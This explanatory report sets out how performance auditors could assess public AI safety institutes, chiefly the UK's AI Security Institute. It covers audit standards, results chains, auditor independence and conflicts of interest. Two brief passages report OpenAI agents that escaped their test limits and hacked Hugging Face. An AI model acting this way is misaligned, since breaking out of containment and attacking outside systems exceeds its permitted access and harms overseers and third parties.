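# Performance auditing and the accountability of public AI safety institutes

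## What performance auditors and public AI safety institutes do

A performance audit is an independent examination of whether a public body or programme is economical, efficient and effective. British auditors usually call it a value-for-money audit. A country's supreme audit institution, its highest public auditor, does most of this work. In the United Kingdom this is the National Audit Office (NAO), and in the United States it is the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Public AI safety institutes, a much newer kind of organisation, are state bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and advise governments and developers on the results. Governments fund them to reduce the harm AI does, and a performance auditor can examine whether the money achieves this.

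### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

The usual starting point is *Performance Audit Principles* (2019), from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), through which national auditors agree common standards. *Performance Audit Principles* defines economy as keeping down the cost of resources while getting them on time and in the right quantity and quality. Efficiency means getting the most out of those resources, and effectiveness means meeting the objectives set and achieving the intended results.

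Suppose an auditor examines how a town council grits its roads in winter. To assess economy, the auditor checks what the council paid for salt and lorries, and whether they arrived before the first frost. Salt that arrives too late is not economical, even at a low price. To assess efficiency, the auditor calculates how many miles the crews treat per tonne of salt and per hour of driving, then compares the results with a benchmark, such as a neighbouring town or the same town three years earlier. A comparison is necessary because INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019) describes efficiency as a relative concept. To assess effectiveness, the auditor checks whether fewer drivers skid. A council can buy salt at a good price and spread it quickly, but still fail on effectiveness if it grits roads that nobody uses while they are icy.

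Auditors call salt, lorries and wages inputs. Miles of treated road are an output, something the body produces. Fewer crashes are an outcome, a change that results from what the body produces. The claimed path from money to fewer crashes is the programme's results chain.

### Other kinds of scrutiny

Public auditors also carry out financial and compliance audits, and INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2025) refers to separate principles for each. A financial audit of the council would check that its accounts correctly state what it spent on salt. A compliance audit would check that it bought the salt lawfully, for example through an open tender. The council could pass both audits even if its roads were icy.

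Programme evaluation is harder to tell apart from performance audit. Evaluators use social-science methods to estimate what a programme changed, and auditors borrow those methods. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the American auditing standards, expressly allows auditors to use them to separate a programme's effects from outside influences. The two practices differ mainly in who does the work and for whom. A ministry often commissions an evaluation of its own programme and decides what the evaluator will examine. Under INTOSAI's principles, a supreme audit institution chooses what to audit within its mandate and should be free to publish its findings. It also considers cost, not only results.

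Inspectors go from unit to unit and check each one against a fixed standard: this lorry's spreader works, that one's is blocked. An AI safety institute resembles an inspectorate in this respect, since its staff examine models one at a time. A performance auditor would examine the institute. (People in the AI industry often call the outside testing of a model an audit too. Model evaluation is the clearer name for that.)

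Performance auditors do not ask whether the government should have wanted a programme at all, though critics may care about that question most. INTOSAI bars them from questioning the intentions and decisions of the legislature. They may report that a flaw in the law has kept a programme from meeting its objectives, and where appropriate they should consider how the legal framework affects the audited body. An auditor would probably not tell Parliament that the UK ought to regulate AI models, but could report any tests that were missed or late because the institute has no legal power to compel anyone.

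### The standards auditors work to

The *Performance Audit Principles* are number 300 in the International Standards of Supreme Audit Institutions (ISSAI). They are general, and an audit office may write its own standards based on them. ISSAI 3000 is stricter, because an office that adopts it must comply with all of its numbered requirements. The accompanying guidance, including *Central Concepts*, is optional.

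American government auditors use GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The 2024 revision applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so it would cover any such audit of the American institute that started now.

These standards leave a lot to judgement. INTOSAI advises against standardising procedures too far, since it considers flexibility and analytical skill more important to a performance audit than prescription. A financial auditor signs a formal opinion on a body's accounts, but a performance auditor does not normally give an overall opinion on whether the body is economical, efficient and effective. INTOSAI's *Central Concepts* even treats such a formal opinion as impossible. An audit of an AI institute would therefore present findings and conclusions and explain the reasoning behind them, rather than give a pass or a fail.

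### From planning to follow-up

INTOSAI divides an audit into planning, conducting, reporting and follow-up, though auditors often move back and forth between them.

Auditors begin planning by choosing a topic, which should be significant, auditable and within their office's mandate. A topic can be significant for social or political reasons as well as financial ones. In a pre-study, the team then learns the subject, decides where it needs outside experts, tries out designs and checks that the necessary data exist. It also decides whether to examine if the programme met its objectives, check if its management systems work properly, or start from a known failure and look for the causes. Some audits combine these approaches.

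Under GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book text on evidence and findings, auditors need enough evidence, and it must be relevant to the question, valid as a measure of what it purports to measure, and reliable when someone checks it. A large volume of evidence does not make up for weakness on any of these criteria. Auditors can't simply accept officials' figures; they must find out what the officials did to make sure the figures were right, and they may need to test the figures themselves.

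INTOSAI acknowledges that even careful audit work often produces evidence that points towards a conclusion without proving it. When the evidence does not exist, auditors may narrow the question, but GAO also requires them to consider whether the gap comes from a weakness in the programme and whether it could itself be the basis for a finding. For example, an institute could be criticised simply for never recording what developers did with its test results.

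Before publication, the audited body can comment on the findings, conclusions and recommendations. The auditors correct factual errors and document their reasons when a comment doesn't lead to a change. The published report sets out the questions, criteria, methods, limits of the data and findings, usually with recommendations. The auditors follow up later. Under INTOSAI's scheme, they determine whether the action taken has resolved the underlying problem, which can persist even when the body carries out a recommendation in full.

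### What a finding contains

GAO builds a finding from four parts. The criterion is the standard, or what ought to be the case. The condition is what the auditor found. The cause is the reason for the gap between the two, and the effect is its result.

In the gritting example, the criterion is the council's own policy that crews must treat the main roads by six in the morning whenever forecasters expect frost. The condition is that crews finished after eight on 11 of last winter's 40 frosty mornings. The auditor traces the cause to a rota that leaves the depot with one driver on Sundays and Mondays. The effect is that police recorded three times as many crashes on the 11 late mornings as on 11 other frosty mornings. Knowing the cause allows the auditor to recommend a new rota, when it could otherwise do little more than tell the council to try harder.

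Not every audit needs all four parts. If the objective is only to establish how far a programme has got, the condition is enough.

A finding of this sort measures a body against a standard. It does not show what would have happened if the body had never existed, which auditors and evaluators call the counterfactual. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors, calls findings that address the counterfactual "impact findings". For these, the auditor compares the situation with the programme to an estimate of the situation without it, and the difference is the effect. For the council, that means estimating how many crashes there would have been on the same mornings, in the same weather, on untreated roads. The auditor might compare crash numbers before and after gritting began, look for a break in a longer run of data, or compare the town with others that do not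 grit. The estimate is always open to dispute because nobody can observe the same roads untreated on the same mornings.

Graduate School USA adds that performance auditors have put most of their effort into ordinary, criterion-based findings. That should lower expectations for audits of AI safety institutes. An auditor can fairly easily establish whether an institute kept to its own testing schedule. To establish whether the testing prevented any harm, the auditor would have to estimate what would have happened without the institute, and there is no similar case without one to use as a comparison.

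### The institutes in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Its staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and research safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control. The institute has tested more than 30 models and is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. It has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

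That is a large budget for a research team but a very small one for a government, so an auditor who chose topics by budget size might never examine AISI. A better reason to examine it, which INTOSAI allows for, is that a topic's social and political importance can be far out of proportion to its cost.

AISI is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, which left it without access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published that October, sets out the technical practices that AISI thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements.

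The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has used the name on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The name probably changed because of an executive order that President Trump signed in late September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the order instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AISI was using the new name by 12 October.

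CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also does work that is not obviously part of a safety institute's role. NIST describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and related research. It assesses foreign systems, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. An auditor judges a body's effectiveness against its actual objectives. Several of CAISSI's objectives have little to do with reducing harm from AI, and a good result on one objective would not be evidence about the others.

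The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. An auditor could therefore ask whether the Office used these powers well. AISI and CAISSI have no such powers, so the more natural question is whether developers did anything differently after receiving advice they were free to ignore. Several national institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which publishes shared testing practices.

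### Activity, reputation and risk

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" over its first three years. Their reasons fall at different points on the results chain. They cite the department's annual report for the claim that AISI's staff have identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which is an output. The institute has drawn top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers, which is a good input. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, which is some evidence of AISI's reputation. Non-profit organisations around the world have adopted its testing tools. This comes closest to an outcome, because people outside the institute now work differently, though it does not show that models are safer. All these claims are probably true, but they could be true even if AI were no less dangerous than it would have been without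 AISI.

GAO gives a close parallel from aviation safety inspections, where the number of inspections completed is an output. An outcome would be the percentage fall in safety problems at later inspections, or the share of problems that follow-up inspectors judge to be corrected. For AISI, the equivalent outcome would be the share of reported weaknesses that were gone when its staff tested the model again. This would be a better measure than the number of tests, but it would not show that AISI had made AI safer. The developer's own testers might have found and fixed the same weaknesses anyway, and the developer's next model might be capable of much more harm.

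Risk can also rise while an institute does its job well. At the end of November 2026, AISI published a letter to the prime minister from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Such a warning is equally consistent with an institute having prevented a great deal of harm or none. An institute can be busy, skilled and respected without anyone, including its own staff, knowing whether it has reduced risk.

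### The audit record so far

A search of the National Audit Office's publications found no value-for-money report on AISI. The latest work on its *Science and innovation* page includes a value-for-money report on innovation in transport, from May 2026, and studies in progress on digital connectivity, pharmaceutical pricing and military drone procurement.

Two other NAO publications are not audits of AISI, though their titles might suggest it. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) concerns the government's own use of the technology, and *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) is a guide to AISI's parent department, not an audit.

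The National Audit Office (NAO) audited the department's accounts for 2025-26 and published the result in July 2026. These accounts include AISI's spending because AISI is part of the department. But auditing accounts is a separate job from reporting on value for money, according to the *NAO annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). Auditors examine departments' accounts every year, whereas performance auditors do not normally return to the same body on a regular cycle, so it is not unusual for a three-year-old institute to have no value-for-money report.

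The NAO's record covers only the UK. In the United States, the GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general, the department's independent watchdog, could audit CAISI. In the EU, the European Court of Auditors could audit the AI Office. The gap in the NAO's list does not show what these three auditors have published on either body.

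## Who can audit an institute, and how independence is lost

Auditors of a public body need a legal right to examine it and protection from losing their jobs for criticising it. INTOSAI's members set out the conditions for this in the Mexico Declaration of 2007, now numbered INTOSAI-P 10. Under the declaration, the law should set up the audit office and protect its independence, and the head of the office should have a secure term. The office should have a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, and freedom to decide what it publishes and when. It should also have a way to follow up its recommendations, and enough money and staff to do its work.

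An office that lacks just one of these protections can be easy to silence. If a minister controls the budget, even a head with a secure term may be unable to afford the specialists needed to audit AI testing.

### The NAO, the GAO and the inspectors general

The NAO meets most of these conditions by law. According to the National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026), its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, serves a single 10-year term and so cannot lose reappointment by criticising the government. The current Comptroller, Gareth Davies, chooses which value-for-money examinations to carry out, decides how to report the results to Parliament, and has a right of access to the documents and staff of the bodies he audits. Statute also makes him the auditor of most of those bodies, so a department that dislikes a report cannot switch to a more lenient auditor.

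The GAO's position is similar. An inspector general is closer to the work, with an office inside the department, but has much less protection.

| | NAO | GAO | Inspector general of a US department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | The monarch, after a House of Commons vote on a motion that the prime minister moves with the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | The president, with the Senate's consent |
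| Term | 10 years, not renewable | 15 years, not renewable | No fixed term |
| Dismissal | The monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament | Impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress for causes listed in law | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| Budget | Parliament | Congress | Congress, on a request that passes through the department and the president |

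Requiring the president to notify Congress before dismissing an inspector general does little to protect the inspector. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge, ruled that the president had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

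For the American institute, this makes the GAO a safer auditor than the Commerce Department's own inspector general. But the GAO also has a weak point, because the president nominates its head. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over in an acting capacity. An acting head does not have the long fixed term that is supposed to make the job secure.

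### Losses that the law does not prevent

An auditor who cannot be fired may still go easy on the body it audits. Rana, Steccolini and colleagues (2022), in *Performance auditing in the public sector*, reviewed 125 papers published between 1971 and 2020 and found a recurring tension between independence and influence. Auditors want officials to act on their reports, and officials are more willing to act on reports they find acceptable, so auditors have a reason to soften their criticism.

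Much of this pressure probably comes when the audited body comments on a draft. Officials should correct factual errors at that stage, but they can also bargain over the wording. Funnell (2011) shows that auditors may modify findings to make them acceptable to governments. Nath and colleagues (2019) are less concerned about such changes because an auditor who compromises may gain credibility and get more recommendations accepted. Compromise seems reasonable on a report's tone but not on its substance. For example, a draft might state that AISI does not know whether developers fixed the weaknesses its staff reported, while the final version states that AISI could strengthen its monitoring of developers' responses. AISI would probably find the second version easier to accept, but it leaves out the original finding.

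Policy is harder for auditors to examine. They have good reasons to stay out of it, and in Australia their mandate prevents them from commenting on government policy. But a narrow audit can miss the most important problem. Radcliffe (2008), also in the review, studied an audit that officials had commissioned to deal with a "financial emergency". The auditors mostly produced a financial diagnosis and left out poverty and housing conditions, although these problems were widely known. Radcliffe calls this "knowing what not to know". An audit of AISI could have the same gap if the auditors treated the institute's lack of legal powers as a policy matter and examined only how well its staff managed without them.

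Giving advice can also compromise auditors. Gendron and colleagues (2001) argue that auditors who advise on management reforms become hard to distinguish from consultants, and that this erodes their independence. If the NAO helped AISI design its performance measures in 2027 and then audited them in 2030, it would be assessing its own advice.

The National Audit Office (NAO) recently had a problem of this kind. In September 2024 it lent one of its directors to the Treasury's Office for Value for Money for 12 months, later extended to 14. The extension broke the ethical standard that British auditors must follow, which limits how long such loans may last. The NAO reported the breach to the regulator and disclosed it in its audit reports on the Treasury's accounts, but maintained that the extra time was necessary to pass on the director's knowledge. That may well be true, but anyone could give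 the same reason for extending a loan beyond the limit.

A smaller pressure comes from the NAO's own quality measures, which include the opinions of senior government officials. In 2025-26, 91% of them rated its financial audit work as good, and 72% said the same of its value-for-money work. The NAO would be wrong to try very hard to close that gap, because some officials will dislike a value-for-money report for its accurate findings.

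It is unclear how common these losses are, and the 125 papers that Rana and colleagues reviewed do not give a rate. Of those papers, 109 were qualitative, most of them case studies, and about two-thirds of the research came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The papers are still decent evidence that well-protected audit offices in stable democracies do soften or narrow their work.

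### When developers can withhold their models

An institute can lose its independence in similar ways, and an auditor would need to check whether it has. AISI's most obvious weakness is that it tests models only when developers choose to share them.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. By late September, Anthropic had not given AISI its newer version, Mythos 5.1.

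The reason was probably a request from the US government. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The timing was awkward for AISI because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

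On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British government early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The usual figure for this episode, 17 days, matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story. An auditor would want to know when AISI asked for each model, when AISI received it and when the developer released it. These dates would show how many models reached users before AISI had tested them, which matters more than the number of days.

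The episode is good evidence that AISI's access is fragile, but weak evidence that AISI might soften its results to keep developers friendly, because the White House request had nothing to do with anything AISI had published. The Star reports that AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which is some evidence against softening. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot compare what it found with what it published.

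An auditor with access to the files could compare AISI's internal notes with its published reports. If AISI's staff wrote "the safeguards failed within six hours" in an internal note, but AISI described the safeguards as "improving" in the published report, the auditor could ask who changed the wording and whether the developer had seen the draft. The same test would apply to the auditor's own drafts.

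Developers also decide how much AISI can learn about the models they do share. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. They can attack a finished model, but to find out why a safeguard failed, they may have to rely on the developer's explanation.

Some MPs were uneasy about voluntary arrangements before the White House request became public. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. She was writing about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give AISI a right to demand models.

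### Staff who come from developers and may go back

People who know how to test the most advanced models often learned to do so at the companies that build them. Jade Leung, former chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), previously led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and The Star reports that some call their time in government a "tour of duty".

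Someone on a temporary appointment who expects to work for a developer afterwards has a conflict of interest, because they have a reason not to embarrass that developer. But hiring only people who have never worked on an advanced model would be a mistake, since former insiders know where to look for problems.

Staff who come from AI developers may also change their minds once they leave those companies. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside AI developers. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes the companies' narrow range of safety strategies partly to groupthink. This is one person's account, and a favourable one, since he calls AISI his favourite job to date, but it is a case of government work making someone more independent of his old employer. Irving is now leaving AISI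 to start a non-profit for AI alignment research and will continue to advise the institute. Since AISI gives grants to outside researchers, it should keep him out of any funding decision that could affect his new organisation.

Financial conflicts are easier to deal with because the auditor can see the money. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found AISI and chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other companies within the institute's scope, and arranged not to gain personally from his stake in a fourth. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside interests.

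Hogarth sold shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job, including anything he did in it. This promise was expensive because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

The influence of future jobs is harder to measure. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research, when he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to keep both posts. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether a conflict could ever be too large to manage by recusal (staying out of particular decisions).

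ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic said Clifford took no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. A government department had approved these controls. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the controls lasted five days after Parliament took up the matter.

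None of this shows that Clifford passed anything to Anthropic or favoured it, and the wall may have worked. But MPs could not see whether it did. Rana and colleagues quote a definition from Funnell and colleagues (2016) that requires auditors to be independent and to be seen to be independent. AISI should apply the same standard to its senior staff.

### Ministers, advisers and the accounting officer

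AISI also has to be independent of ministers, and its position in relation to them changed in July 2026. The government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where AISI had begun, and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The Cabinet Office therefore now answers for AISI through its accounting officer, the senior official personally accountable to Parliament for the department's spending. A Cabinet Office job advertisement gives that duty to the permanent secretary. Cat Little, the permanent secretary, signed a February 2026 letter to the prime minister as "Accounting Officer for the Cabinet Office" (Little, 2026). She has since accepted a post at another department, but the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary*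 (2026) states that she will stay until a successor is in place.

AISI's accounting officer in early December 2026 is almost certainly Little, and from 1 January 2027 it is probably Juliet Chua. The Cabinet Office's *Juliet Chua appointed as the Interim Permanent Secretary* (2026) gives Chua's new department as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which was created in July and houses 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Neither announcement mentions AISI or names its accounting officer, so this conclusion rests on the posts the two women hold. An auditor should first get the accounting officer's name in writing.

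The reorganisation would also complicate an audit. AISI spent most of its history in a department that no longer exists, and some of the officials who made the decisions will have moved. The minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments. In a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Dunlop warns of confusion unless the prime minister makes clear who is responsible for what (*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*).

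There is also a conflict inside the Cabinet Office. Along with AISI, it took over the government's AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI. If AISI's testers found weak safeguards in a model just as the Cabinet Office was introducing it across the civil service, the same permanent secretary would answer for both the warning and the rollout. The old department had a similar conflict, since one director general, Ollie Ilott, was responsible for both "AI opportunities" and AISI. The move has brought the conflict closer to the prime minister.

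Some of AISI's leaders have also advised the government. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's director since August, previously advised the government on AI and investment, an appointment Trendall reported in March in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) says he also played a key role in setting up AISI.

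These links let a small institute put a worrying test result in front of the prime minister quickly, and AISI's public warning to Andy Burnham in November suggests that its leaders are willing to tell him unwelcome things. But the links also make AISI's influence harder to check. An auditor who wants to know whether AISI's advice changed a policy would normally ask both the adviser and the person advised, and see if their accounts agree. If the same person ran the research and then advised the prime minister on it, the auditor has one witness instead of two. Emails and meeting notes from the time would be better evidence than an interview.

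### Who is able to judge AISI's work

The NAO can check on its own whether AISI spent its grant money lawfully, but it probably needs outside help to judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was any good. Most of the people best able to help are connected to AISI in some way.

AISI's own staff are the most obvious experts but the least suitable. Its former staff may have designed the tests they would be auditing. Many other experts work for AI developers, which have an interest in how AISI grades their models. Academics and non-profit researchers may have had an AISI grant or want one. Experts from other countries' institutes look more promising, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that those institutes were often set up with British help and that several use Inspect, AISI's testing software. Any flaw in Inspect may therefore affect their tests too.

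It would be easy to conclude from this that nobody can audit AISI properly. I don't think the evidence supports that.

Many problems with AI tests also occur in other fields, so experts who have never worked for a developer such as OpenAI can spot them. A statistician can tell whether the sample was too small, and an experienced laboratory scientist can tell whether the graders knew which model had produced the answers. For questions that need an AI specialist, the auditor could give the same test records to two specialists with opposing ties, such as a developer's former employee and a known critic of AISI, and have each write an opinion before seeing the other's. NAO staff already sign a declaration of independence before each audit, and outside experts could do the same.

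The auditor would also depend on AISI for records. If AISI's staff keep the only list of weaknesses they have reported to developers, they could leave out embarrassing ones or lose track of others. An auditor can spot such gaps much more easily by choosing the sample itself, for example by picking ten models from the developers' public announcements and asking AISI for everything it holds on each.

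The NAO has no right to see some of the most useful records, because its right of access applies to the bodies it audits, and private developers are not among them. The auditor can read AISI's copy of an email reporting a weakness to Anthropic, but it would need Anthropic's consent to see the engineering record that shows whether anyone fixed the weakness, as would AISI.

Lending an auditor to AISI for a year could build up knowledge, but the NAO's experience with the Treasury suggests keeping any such loan short. Whoever goes should not audit AISI afterwards.

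### Questions about independence

An auditor planning the work, or an MP reading the result, could ask:

- Who can dismiss the head of the audit office, and has anyone recently dismissed an auditor in a similar post?
- Who sets the audit office's budget, and does it cover outside specialists?
- Has the audit office advised AISI, or lent it staff, on anything that it will now examine?
- Which findings changed between the draft and the published report, who asked for the changes, and what evidence did they give?
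- Did the auditors leave out a known problem because it touched on government policy?
- Which models did AISI ask for and not receive, or receive only after release?
- Did a developer see AISI's results before publication, and what changed afterwards?
- Which senior staff have worked for a developer, hold shares in one, or have discussed a job with one?
- Which of AISI's leaders also advise ministers, and on what?
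- Who is AISI's accounting officer today, and who held that duty when AISI took the decisions under examination?
- What ties do the auditor's technical experts have to AISI, its grants, its software and the developers?
- Which records did the auditor choose, and which did AISI choose?

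## Setting the audit question and the criteria

An auditor cannot start work on the question most people would want an audit to answer, "does the institute reduce risk?", until it specifies which risk, over what period, and how large a reduction would be enough. Otherwise, two competent auditors could read the same files and reach opposite answers.

Under INTOSAI's guidance on the audit process, *GUID 3920* (2025), the audit team settles the questions and criteria during planning. The performance audit handbook from IDI (2025), the INTOSAI body that helps audit offices build their skills, includes a technique called issue analysis. The auditor keeps splitting the main question into smaller ones until the team could answer each from records, interviews or tests.

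One of the smaller questions might be: "Of the serious weaknesses that AISI reported to developers between April 2025 and March 2026, how many did the developers fix before release?" This question covers a definite group of weaknesses, a set period, and an event that either happened or did not. It is far narrower than the original question, so the auditor needs several like it, and the results chain to show how they fit together.

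The auditor also has to decide how many of the steps from research to public safety the AI Security Institute (AISI) answers for. AISI's website gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so that they can keep the public safe. By that wording, AISI provides the understanding and governments use it to protect the public. It makes more sense to audit every step and record who controls each one than to stop at the understanding AISI provides. Stopping there would be fair to AISI but would not tell taxpayers whether anyone had used its work.

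### The results chain, link by link

AISI's model testing is supposed to work like this: funding and staff lead to model access, access allows evaluations, AISI passes on the findings, developers or governments change something, and there are fewer or smaller harms. Each step relies on an assumption that could be false. (AISI's research grants need a separate chain, because a grant can pay off without AISI testing anything.)

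The step from funding and staff to model access assumes that developers will share models with a capable institute. Funding helps indirectly, because it pays for good testers whose help developers may want, but it does not oblige developers to hand over a model. The department's permanent secretary reported in July 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major developers. An auditor should read those agreements, because one might commit a developer to sharing every new model a month before release, and another only to discussing access.

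To evaluate a model, the AI Security Institute (AISI) needs enough time with it, and the version it tests has to resemble the one people will use. If a developer changes the safeguards after testing, the results may no longer apply. Pre-release testing also assumes that the danger begins at release, which has become harder to defend. In October 2026, AISI wrote that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were still inside a test, so checking finished models shortly before launch would not have prevented the hack.

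In the step from evaluations to findings passed on, the auditor assumes that the tests are sound and that AISI reports the results to someone who can act on them, early enough and in terms they understand. If a correct result arrives after launch, it may still help with the next model, but it will not have protected users of the current one.

An audit finding leads to change only if the recipient agrees with it and acts on it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

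It is often hard to tell whose advice influenced a government. AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. The next day he quoted the letter to MPs and announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The letter itself can hardly have caused this, because governments do not usually design a cabinet committee overnight, but earlier conversations with AISI may have. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister credits AISI, the AI companies and other leaders for his intervention. Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, adds that its report had set out many of the same principles a fortnight before. AISI probably had some influence, but an auditor would need the earlier papers to judge how much.

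A change leads to fewer or smaller harms only if it deals with a real cause of harm and the harm does not simply move elsewhere. Suppose AISI finds that a model will help users write malicious software, and the developer repairs it. Some of those users may switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, so total harm might barely fall even though the repair worked.

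A rise in reported harm would not show that AISI had failed, either. The prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but attackers had better tools, and victims may have become quicker to report. Estimating what AISI changed requires estimating what would have happened without it, which is a separate task from laying out the chain.

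### What the department measured

The annual report of AISI's former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), is a good place to try this out. The report, published in July 2026, covers April 2025 to March 2026 and sorts the department's work into four outcomes. AISI's work comes under "technology you can trust".

That outcome has one indicator, the percentage of UK adults who say they came across potentially harmful online content or behaviour in the previous four weeks. The figure comes from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, and covers about 50 types of harm.

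| Survey period | Adults reporting potentially harmful content or behaviour |
|---|---|
| April–May 2022 | 63% |
| July 2023 | 68% |
| May–June 2024 | 68% |
| June–July 2025 | 66% |

This percentage may be a reasonable indicator for online safety policy, but it is useless for judging AISI. It would not change if a model gave one person real help with a biological weapon, and it might fall to 50% even if AISI did nothing, because social media companies had removed a great deal of abuse. The latest survey also took place in the first four months of the financial year, so it could not have reflected most of AISI's work that year.

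The department set no target for this figure. Under the heading "whether performance has met expectation", it explains what counts as harmful content and why the numbers have changed, but never states what it expected. It did set targets elsewhere, such as for gigabit broadband to reach 85% of premises by the end of 2025. Coverage was 86% by July that year.

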